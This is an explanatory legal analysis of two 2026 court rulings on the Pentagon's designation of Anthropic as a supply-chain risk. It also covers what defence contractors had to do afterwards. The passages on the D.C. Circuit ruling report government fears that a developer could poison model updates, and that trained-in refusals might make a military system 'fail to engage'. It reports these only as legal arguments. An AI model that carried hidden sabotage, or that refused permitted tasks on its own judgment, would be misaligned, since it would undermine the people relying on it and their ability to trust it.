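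During that time the government produced its administrative record, the documents on which an agency bases a decision. Both sides then asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if no important fact is genuinely disputed. The government left Anthropic's technical evidence largely unanswered. It no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not claim that its audit had found any wrongdoing. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic in particular not to poison a future version.

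### Retaliation for speech

A company that accuses the government of punishing its speech must show that the speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin relied on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public union's bargaining over pay and benefits as speech on matters of great public concern. By the same reasoning, a company arguing about the limits of military AI does not lose protection because it is also negotiating. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the measures were chilling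 professional debate about the technology's risks.

As evidence of motive, Lin cited the posts of 27 February and Michael's complaints about the press. She read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure, because the private talks were respectful and Amodei had offered to help with a change of supplier. The memorandum supports her view of the motive better than the posts do, because in the posts Trump and Hegseth also complained about terms of service and "veto power", which were matters of contract.

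Lin did not accept that the government would have seen the same risk if the company had refused privately. She found no sign in the record that the government distrusted the company before the dispute became public. She also took the government's theory of secret alterations as an admission that signing on 27 February would not have spared the company from designation.

That inference is open to challenge. The government could reply that the refusal itself made it suspicious, so a company that signed would never have come under suspicion. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin stressed that the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement, but that was also the day the deadline expired. Her finding is stronger where it rests on the breadth of the measures, because a private refusal might explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from weapons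 systems but hardly explains a ban at the National Endowment for the Arts.

The government also argued that officials angry about speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought the continued talks showed the opposite. Michael was privately close to a deal while Hegseth and Trump were publicly punishing the company, which suggested to her that the government could accept Anthropic's bargaining position but objected to the publicity.

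Courts give the government more leeway to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under a test named after *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a schoolteacher, they weigh the speech against the government's interest in running its own operations. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a dissatisfied customer would end its contract, not tell other companies to avoid the supplier. The government's lawyer had conceded that the test does not cover actions outside a contractual relationship.

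Lin added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*. She reasoned that its measures went far beyond what any risk of a poisoned model called for, and that officials had not acted as though they feared sabotage, since they had earlier threatened to compel Anthropic's services and later showed interest in Mythos. At the hearing, government counsel would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin quoted the exchange to warn where the government's argument led.

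An appeal would probably rely on a Ninth Circuit decision from earlier in 2026, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The judges found that hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points did not prove retaliation, because the government would have issued the order anyway. Lin distinguished that case because the hostility towards Anthropic appears in the challenged orders themselves.

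### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a protected interest. Reputation alone is not a protected interest, so Anthropic also had to show that it had lost something it had a legal right to. In 1971, the Supreme Court found both harms in a case about a law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbade others to sell them liquor. Nine days before Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit found both harms in the case of Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Lin reasoned that Anthropic, like Hesai, had suffered a public stigma and lost the right to compete for government work.

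The government said Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, citing reports from April and June of its growing revenue. That growth came while the injunction protected the company, so Lin gave it little weight. The government also argued that a hearing after the designation was enough, since Anthropic had 30 days to ask for reconsideration and could sue.

The government may wait to hold a hearing until after it acts only if it has a strong reason to act first. Warning a terrorist group before freezing its accounts, for instance, would give it time to move the money. Lin saw no such urgency here, because the Pentagon decides when to install each new model. Hegseth had also allowed up to six months for the transition, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that an enemy may have sabotaged the software. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, since the government filed its entire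 record on the public docket.

An earlier hearing might have changed the result. Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, rested on what Lin called a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected in a letter. The lack of an earlier hearing is probably the most secure ground for her ruling, since it does not depend on anyone's motives, but on its own it would have given Anthropic the least. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit sent the listing back for a proper procedure without striking it down.

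### The meaning of "adversary"

Lin rejected the "operational veto" argument in Michael's memorandum. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, not openly stated contract terms. The 2010 Senate report mentions counterfeit or malicious code and other defects that suppliers might introduce.

In court the government argued instead that Anthropic's hostile statements and its question about a military operation raised the risk that it would turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. The government also said judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about such risks. Lin accepted that she owed deference but found no reasoning to defer to. In her view, many suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update, and Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public. In March she had called it an "Orwellian notion" that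 disagreement could make an American company a potential saboteur.

The judge based her decision on the lack of any concrete reason to expect a covert act. She thought Congress had mainly foreign agents and terrorists in mind, but she did not hold that an adversary must be foreign. The Pentagon could still use section 3252 against an American supplier if it had evidence that the supplier was hiding malicious code.

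### Procedural errors

Hegseth stated, as section 3252 requires, that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the identical letters he sent to six congressional committees did not discuss any alternative. Michael wrote the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence. He explained that his office had taken over AI supply-chain assessments after reorganisations in 2025, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulation.

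The government mainly argued that these errors were harmless, citing Hegseth's commitment to his course of action and the fact that Congress had not asked for more information. Courts excuse a procedural error only if it clearly had no bearing on the decision. Lin would not assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision with better information, or that Congress would have done nothing if he had briefed it properly. The government's argument also has a weakness, since an official who would not change his mind whatever the facts has not really made the determination the statute requires.

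### The ban on all business with Anthropic

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. It argued that his post was therefore not a final agency action, the kind of decision a court can review. On this view, the judge should assume that Hegseth did not mean what he wrote, because he could not legally order it.

Lin replied that if an order's illegality put it beyond review, courts could never strike down an illegal order. Hegseth headed the department, wrote that the ban took effect immediately and that the decision was final, and never withdrew it. He could also enforce it in practice, because the Pentagon can quietly decline to give a contractor its next contract. Law firms were already advising clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

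### Arbitrary reasoning

Federal agencies must give real reasons for what they do. A court may strike down a decision that ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts the evidence or rests on a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for a census question because it did not match what the record showed about the decision. Lin applied that case to the designation.

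Lin relied heavily on the order of events, because Michael supplied the reasons only after Hegseth announced the result. The only earlier document was a contractor's preliminary "due diligence" report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later cited. The government pointed to a Supreme Court ruling that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal process starts. Lin noted that in that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied once. She also counted the government's changing account of the danger against it.

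Judges reviewing an agency's decision usually consider only the agency's own record, but they can look beyond it if there are signs of bad faith. Lin therefore admitted Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, although she said her conclusion did not depend on it. The email is damaging but has an innocent reading, since a negotiator might consider a supplier dangerous only while it insists on certain terms, and keep trying to get it to drop them. The danger would then be contractual, though, and Lin had held that section 3252 does not cover contractual dangers.

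### The remedy, the lost claims and the appeal

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. She refused, because the designation was wrong in substance as well as procedure and the government had shown no harm from five months without it. She also denied the government's request for another seven-day delay.

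National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes the separate relief order that accompanied the judgment on 27 August. Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban, and the orders by which nine agencies had carried out Trump's instruction. She permanently barred the remaining defendants from enforcing the measures, ordered them to withdraw their guidance, and kept the power to enforce compliance. Trump was not a party to the case, so the injunction applies to the agencies under him.

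Paragraph 14 of the order leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products or move to another supplier by lawful means. The Pentagon can therefore keep demanding "all lawful uses" from anyone who wants a contract. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, welcomed the ruling and said the company remained focused on working with the government.

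Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin held that breaking a procurement statute does not by itself violate the separation of powers, and that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. Anthropic also lost part of its claim that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps. Lin rejected the description by the Treasury, the State Department and others of their removal of Claude as "internal IT housekeeping". Four bodies that had not acted on Trump's order, including the Social Security Administration, won on every claim.

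The Ninth Circuit had put the appeal against the March injunction on hold on 27 April, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to National Law Review, the final judgment probably made that appeal obsolete, and the government needed to file a new one within 60 days, by 26 October. Axios reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. It is unclear whether it appealed in time.

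### Objections to the ruling

Michael summarized the Pentagon's basic complaint to reporters in February, saying that an AI company cannot sell to the department and then not let it "do Department of War things". The best version of this argument is about dependence. Once the military has built intelligence or command systems around a model, replacing it takes months, so a supplier that keeps a say over lawful uses has power over operations, whatever its motives. A government should not have to wait for proof of malice before removing that power.

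Lin's ruling largely answers this objection, because it lets the Pentagon refuse such terms and change suppliers. The objection is a good reason to do so, but it does not make Anthropic a likely saboteur, and it is irrelevant to whether a defence contractor may use Claude in its customer service.

Lin's answer is less convincing where Claude reaches the Pentagon inside another company's product. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules do not deal well with subcontractors. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never raised the problem, which is a fair point about the record, and that existing rules seem to cover it. But the rule she cited restricts subcontracts only with companies that the government has suspended, debarred or proposed for debarment, or that have been voluntarily excluded. It also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon would therefore have had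 to start proceedings against Anthropic, and the exemption might still have covered some versions of Claude. The Pentagon could presumably have banned Claude in its contracts with the companies that build its systems instead. That would be slower but would need no finding about sabotage.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports a harder objection from the D.C. Circuit majority. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. This weakens Lin's distinction between open terms and covert acts, because users may not know when a model will act on a restriction even if the company has announced it.

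Lin decided this point only on the evidence before her. The government did not rebut Anthropic's account of its limited control over Claude, and it offered no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss a hidden fault. It might have succeeded with better evidence about how training affects a model's refusals. But Lin also ruled on the law. Under her reading of section 3252, the Pentagon could not designate a company for its openly stated contract terms, however carefully it prepared the paperwork. National Law Review's conclusion that the designation "failed on the record rather than on the law" is therefore only half right.

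## The Washington appeals court ruling for the designation

Judge Lin could not review the section 4713 designation, because Congress requires every challenge to such an exclusion to go to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April 2026 that court refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

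The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk under section 4713 without intending harm. In its view, Anthropic qualified because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and because the Pentagon had reason to doubt that Claude would do what the military needed in an operation.

### The refusal of a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked the court for a stay, which would suspend the designation while the case went on. Judges deciding on a stay consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that no later judgment can repair, and where the public interest lies. The panel did not assess Anthropic's chances of winning because the other considerations already favoured the Pentagon. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* quotes the panel's statement that it did "not broach the merits at this time".

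The judges accepted that Anthropic faced some irreparable harm. Agencies had ended contracts, business customers were leaving, and the company could not claim damages from the government for lost sales even if it won. But the judges described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They weighed it against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" with Iran.

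Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it. This was a good argument against the claim that Claude was dangerous, but a weaker one for a stay, because a military with Claude still in its systems during a war had a reason to want control over how and when to remove it.

Henderson took part in the order and published no dissent, so the refusal was a poor predictor of her final vote. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

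### The argument in May and the second petition

The Pentagon argued in its 6 May brief that Hegseth had acted well within the discretion the law gives him (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). Fifteen outside briefs from supporters including 149 former judges, retired senior officers, trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic. One other brief, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, backed the Pentagon.

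At the argument on 19 May, Katsas and Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision to reduce a supply risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas as saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", though *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reported that both sides faced hard questions.

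Unpredictability was a weak ground for singling out Anthropic, given what the government conceded in California about other developers' models. The September opinion rests more narrowly on what Anthropic deliberately builds into Claude and on what happened when the Pentagon wanted fewer limits.

Two days after the argument, the judges ordered both sides to file more briefs. On 3 June, before those were due, the Pentagon answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration by reaffirming the designation. Anthropic then filed a protective petition against the new decision, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. Companies file such petitions in case the court decides that the new decision has replaced the old one, which would leave the original petition with nothing to challenge. The court joined the two petitions on 24 June and denied both in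 September.

### What counts as manipulation

The section 4713 definition lists sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction before the words "otherwise manipulate", and it covers every stage of a product's life from design to retirement. It also requires that the person act so as to spy or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way the product works.

Anthropic argued that the law describes hostile conduct and that Hegseth had never found the company malicious. The majority replied with a dictionary definition of "manipulate", to "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

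Anthropic designs Claude to refuse some uses, so it controls how Claude works. Katsas therefore thought the Pentagon faced a "certainty" of manipulation, not only a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He added that the court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". Anthropic could still be designated because the words "any person" cover an honest American company as well as a foreign spy.

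The statute's wording gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and a supplier can extract data for ordinary commercial reasons. "Deny" also fits the facts well, because a model that refuses a task denies the user that function.

But words in a list usually take some of their meaning from the words around them, and this list includes sabotage. If "manipulate" means no more than "control", it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage or malicious functions. Every manufacturer controls how its own product works, so that definition would cover every technology supplier and do little to distinguish risky suppliers from safe ones.

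Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. He concedes that hearings, committee reports and floor speeches do not settle what a law means, though they would help most with a word like "manipulate", which has both an innocent and a sinister sense in ordinary English.

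The statute still requires an agency head to find that the designation is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. After this ruling, those two findings are nearly all that distinguishes a dangerous supplier from an inconvenient one, and the judges gave Hegseth considerable latitude on both.

### Restrictions that the developer cannot touch after delivery

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had abandoned Michael's original claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment before the court ruled. The majority did not need that claim because it found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

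The text supports this step better than it supports the broad meaning of "manipulate", because Congress listed design and production among the stages when manipulation can happen. A developer that shapes a model before delivery has affected its design, regardless of what access it has later.

In the opinion, on file with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Katsas used Anthropic's own account of its training. The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had described the result as a model that follows "a set of normative principles", and Amodei had written of giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic offers these descriptions as reasons to trust Claude, but a military buyer can read them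 as a sign that the model has its own views about which orders to carry out.

Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk. Anthropic is clearly able to do so, because it already trains its models to refuse weapons requests, but its willingness is an inference. The two disputed restrictions existed only as written terms, and no evidence before the California court showed that Anthropic had trained either of them into Claude Gov or planned to.

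The majority relied partly on past incidents in which built-in restrictions stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that Anthropic later resolved those problems. That is true and counts against any suspicion of malice, but it matters less under the majority's reading, because a later fix does little for a commander whose system has already refused a task at the wrong moment.

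The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The dispute is the weaker of the majority's two grounds, since Michael's own memorandum had treated the use as permitted. A supplier's question about a mission is a reasonable basis for doubting how it will read its contract, but is little evidence of whether the model will refuse.

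Courts require an agency's record to reasonably support its judgment about a danger, but not to prove that the danger will come about. Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgment. A reader who thinks the Pentagon was probably wrong about Claude Gov could still agree with him, if wrongly trusting the model might leave a weapons system idle during an attack.

### Milder measures and late notice

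Anthropic also disputed Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the court rejected the argument. The presence of Claude in other companies' systems supports the Pentagon's position, though a clause in the Pentagon's contracts with those companies might have been enough.

Hegseth used the statute's exception for urgent cases to skip the usual 30 days for a reply, and the majority accepted that he could. The urgency is open to question, because 30 days would have fitted within the time the Pentagon allowed for removing Anthropic's products. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove them "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon could answer that it needed to stop new purchases and new uses immediately, even if removing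 products already in use took months.

According to the petition, the majority treated any procedural shortfalls as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to make that assumption about section 3252. The Pentagon's decision of 3 June gives the D.C. Circuit's view some factual support, because officials had Anthropic's objections by then and reached the same result. But an agency defending a decision in court has strong reasons to reaffirm it, so the June decision is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done on 3 March if someone had first corrected Michael's mistakes about access.

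On Anthropic's due process claim, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Anthropic did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, fifteen days after the notice. Its best precedent may be the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August on Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list. The next day, Anthropic sent the panel a newly issued decision, presumably that one. It now argues that the September ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process cases.

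The majority's broad reading of the statute also complicates the question of stigma. If a designation no longer implies bad conduct, it should do less damage to a company's reputation, and so require less procedure beforehand. But few people outside the court understand the label that way. Hegseth responded to the ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), without mentioning the company's intentions.

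### Free speech

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had punished it for its public positions on AI safety. The majority found that Hegseth excluded the company because it would not accept a contract term he considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

This finding has a solid basis, since Hegseth tied his threat of a designation to the contract term before Amodei publicly refused that term.

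Michael's memorandum is harder to fit into this account, because he listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The majority also distinguished between refusing a term and advocating regulation. This does not cover Anthropic's public statements about the refusal, which Lin had treated as protected speech and as the main thing the government was punishing.

The scope of the case helps explain the difference. Lin was also judging much wider measures, which a missing contract term hardly explains. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems and the contract work connected with them. A customer concerned only about the missing term might well have wanted that exclusion.

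### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about what the statute covers, writing that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist a company, ABC News reported. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did" fall within the definition, but its writer must have dropped a "not".) In her view, Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

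She also said that, under the majority's reading, a defense secretary could demand new terms from any contractor, which would then have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted by MeriTalk. She did not believe Congress intended this.

Her reading would have ended the case early. If openly enforced restrictions are not a supply-chain risk, Hegseth had no statutory power to impose the exclusion, and the court would not have needed to decide whether milder measures were available, whether late notice did any harm, or whether he acted because of a contract term or a press statement.

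Katsas's broadest answer to this kind of objection is that weighing the competing risks is a job for the president and the defense secretary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. That is persuasive about whether to put Claude in a weapons system, and neither Lin nor Anthropic disputes that the Pentagon may refuse to. It is less persuasive about the reach of section 4713, because Congress sets the balance between the Pentagon and its suppliers by statute, and judges decide what a statute means. Henderson's scenario fairly describes what the ruling permits. A secretary using the power this way would still have to sign findings about necessity, but this case suggests that a refused contract term can be the main support for them.

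### Why both rulings can stand

The majority found no conflict with the California decision. Section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" may do, and that word implies hostile or subversive conduct. Section 4713 concerns "any person," and the majority read it as not requiring a bad motive. Anthropic can therefore meet the definition in Section 4713 without meeting the one in Section 3252.

That explanation covers the statutory claims. On free speech and fair procedure, the two courts applied the same Constitution to the same officials and many of the same events but reached opposite conclusions. Neither court has to follow the other, and both judgments can take effect because they concern different government actions. Lin's order does not affect the section 4713 designation, which a federal district court in California has no power to undo.

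Each side won one case, but the combined result favours the Pentagon. Either designation was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's national security systems, so the government needed to win only once, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out. Anthropic's California victory mainly protects its business with civilian agencies and its customers' work outside defence contracts.

### The request for a rehearing

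On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider, or the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case again (rehearing en banc). According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also challenged the rulings on notice, due process and retaliation. A week later Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, joined other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians in urging the full court to take the case.

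Appeals courts seldom rehear cases this way. They usually require either a conflict with their own earlier decisions or a question of exceptional importance. The government addressed that standard in its opposition of 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

This is hard to accept if the majority's reading is right. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the ruling as potentially extending the law to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans, and most large AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. The government reasonably points out that agencies have hardly ever used the power, so the full court could wait to see whether they start.

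Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Those reversals show that the court is willing to do this, but they are weak evidence for a forecast without a count of the similar petitions it turned down. The split panel, the warning in Henderson's dissent and the August decision on Hesai seem like better reasons to expect a rehearing.

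The court had not announced a decision on the petition by early December. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it or the Pentagon withdraws it.

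## What defence contractors had to do

After the two rulings, a defence contractor that used Claude faced one designation that a court had struck down and another that was still in force. Over seven months, it had also received instructions that differed in breadth and legal force. The broadest had no basis in law, and those that could bind a contractor did so only through its individual contracts.

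### From a post on X to a contract clause

In a post on 27 February, Hegseth told every company that does business with the US military to stop "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that covered an aircraft maker whose marketing staff use Claude, and a cloud provider that sells Claude to hospitals. Venable pointed to one close precedent, the part of section 889 that stops contractors from using Huawei's equipment even in work that has nothing to do with the government. But Congress enacted that ban, while no statute backed Hegseth's.

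Contractors still had reason to take the post seriously. Mortlock and colleagues could not rule out the Pentagon threatening other companies with a similar designation if they kept dealing with Anthropic, even outside government work.

The formal designations were narrower, because they concerned only what the Pentagon buys. When the Pentagon confirmed on 5 March that it had notified Anthropic, Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the decision could force other government contractors to stop using Claude. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered them to stop in a memorandum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memorandum 5 March, while press reports give 6 March.

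Davies gave every part of the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks, and from the lists and marketplaces through which it buys technology. She applied the ban to all current and future contracts with the defence industrial base. Contracting officers, who sign and manage the government's contracts, had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had until the end of the 180 days to certify that they had complied (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

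Only Davies could grant an exemption, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She would consider one for a mission-critical activity with "no viable alternative" if the unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk. The exemptions would have kept Claude in the most important work, which seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage an operation. The Pentagon seems to have recognised that losing Claude overnight could also endanger an operation.

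On 2 April, a week after Judge Lin's injunction, Davies issued a second memorandum that repeated the first almost word for word. One key difference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that the new version no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The new version also restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline from 2 to 29 September. The injunction probably explains the missing phrase, because it suspended the risk finding but still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers. An order that simply removed a supplier's products was therefore easier to defend than one based on that finding.

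The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July, four months after Davies signed her first memorandum, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any Anthropic products in their systems by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, to leave four weeks for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had already heard from the laboratory, but any that learned of the September deadline from this notice had less than eight weeks to meet it.

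### One contractor, three uses of Claude

What a contractor had to do depended greatly on which instruction applied. For example, a hypothetical contractor uses Claude in three ways. Claude summarises field reports inside a command system the contractor built for an army headquarters. The contractor's engineers use Claude to write code for a program that military bases use to order spare parts. Claude also answers patients' questions in software the contractor sells to hospitals.

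| Does the instruction forbid Claude? | Inside the command system | To write the spare-parts program | In the hospital software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | Yes, after a transition of up to six months | Yes, immediately | Yes, immediately |
| Section 3252 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Section 4713 | Yes, once a contracting officer applies the order to the contract | Yes, on the same condition | No |
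| The law after both rulings | As under section 4713 | As under section 4713 | No |

Section 3252 covers national security systems and the technology that the Pentagon buys to put into them. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from the command system because it is a national security system, but a program for ordering spare parts ordinarily doesn't fall into that category.

The answer would be less clear if the engineers were using Claude to write code for the command system. As the California court described it, the Pentagon's regulation covers equipment that a contractor uses if the contract requires it, or requires its use to a significant extent, but not equipment that the contractor acquires incidentally. A coding assistant that the engineers chose for themselves seems to fall outside the regulation. The Pentagon could reply that a corrupted model might write corrupted code into a weapon,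 which is close to what Congress feared in 2010.

The standard contract clause that implements section 4713 gives it a wider reach. The clause forbids a contractor to provide or use a banned supplier's products "as part of the performance of the contract". The engineers used Claude to perform the contract, even though the Pentagon receives only the spare-parts program's code and no copy of Claude.

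In a brief to the D.C. Circuit, four technology trade associations reduced the test to whether Claude is "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract" (Wolff, Das and colleagues, 2026, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*). The associations sided with Anthropic and had an interest in stressing the burden, but the wording of the clause supports their reading.

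The hospital software falls outside the clause, although the same company makes it. According to Mondaq, a contractor's unrelated commercial or office use of Claude isn't necessarily forbidden just because it also works for the Pentagon. But the contractor must be able to show that it keeps the two apart. Before it bids for a new contract under the clause, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" and state whether it will supply or use banned products. The separation is likely to be weakest where teams share tools. If engineers on the spare-parts program and the hospital software share a Claude account, the contractor may struggle to prove which team used it for what.

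The designation alone also does not require the contractor to remove Anthropic's products or certify that it has done so. Those duties begin only when a Pentagon contracting officer gives it specific written direction, which the officer can do by amending a solicitation or modifying an existing contract. If the officer for the command system modifies that contract and the officer for the spare-parts program does nothing, the contractor must take Claude out of the command system, but its engineers may still use it to write the spare-parts program. This may not last long, since Davies had told officials to put the restriction into every contract.

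Once the clause and the order apply, the contractor must periodically check the government's online contracting register for new orders and report any banned product it finds it has supplied or used.

Lin's rulings mattered most for this contractor's hospital business. Without them, selling Claude to hospitals would have defied a standing order from the defense secretary. The September ruling in Washington left the section 4713 order in force for both Pentagon products.

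The Air Force laboratory's July notice only partly fits the rule about written direction. It was in writing and set a deadline, but it referred to contract modifications that had not yet been made. According to Breaking Defense, the laboratory wanted to know about any use of Anthropic in its contractors' systems, which is more than the clause covers. A lawyer could argue that the duty to remove Claude would begin only with the modification, and only for that contract, but a company that hopes to win the laboratory's next contract has little reason to make that case.

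### Certifying that Claude is gone

Certifying that no trace of a model remains anywhere in a contract is much harder than removing it from one program, which is a defined engineering job. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer whom Alper quoted, said most vendors would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. They might not be able to tell, for example, whether their software contains open-source code that came from the company. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

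Wolff and colleagues described the same difficulty for contractors. Companies use Claude to write code at every level of their software, and often cannot tell afterwards which lines it helped write. Some also use it to test whether their products meet the government's security standards. Others use it to find and fix vulnerabilities, so dropping it could temporarily make a product less secure.

It is unclear what a contractor should do about code that Claude wrote before the ban. If the Pentagon fears that Anthropic might plant hidden faults, removing the model would not fix any already in the code. If ordinary testing is enough to make the old code safe, it is harder to explain why the contractor may not use Claude to write new code and test it the same way. The clause covers what a contractor provides or uses in performing the contract, but it doesn't specify whether code that Claude wrote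 last year still counts as an Anthropic product.

Subcontractors make it harder to find every use of Claude. A prime contractor may buy a component from a software firm that relies on another firm's service, which in turn uses Claude, and the end user may see no sign of this. Breaking Defense noted that just compiling an accurate inventory, before removing anything, could be complex. Contractors reported their findings through an online form.

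The trade associations also complained that contractors had too little time. Contractors formally had the same 180 days as the Pentagon, but the associations wrote in April that officials were asking for compliance within days or weeks, contract by contract. They said that replacing Claude would take some members at least six months, and that these members had found no workable substitute for some tasks. The standard clause lets a contractor ask for a waiver, but the associations said that Davies's memorandum prohibited waivers and allowed only temporary exemptions, which a Pentagon unit had to request.

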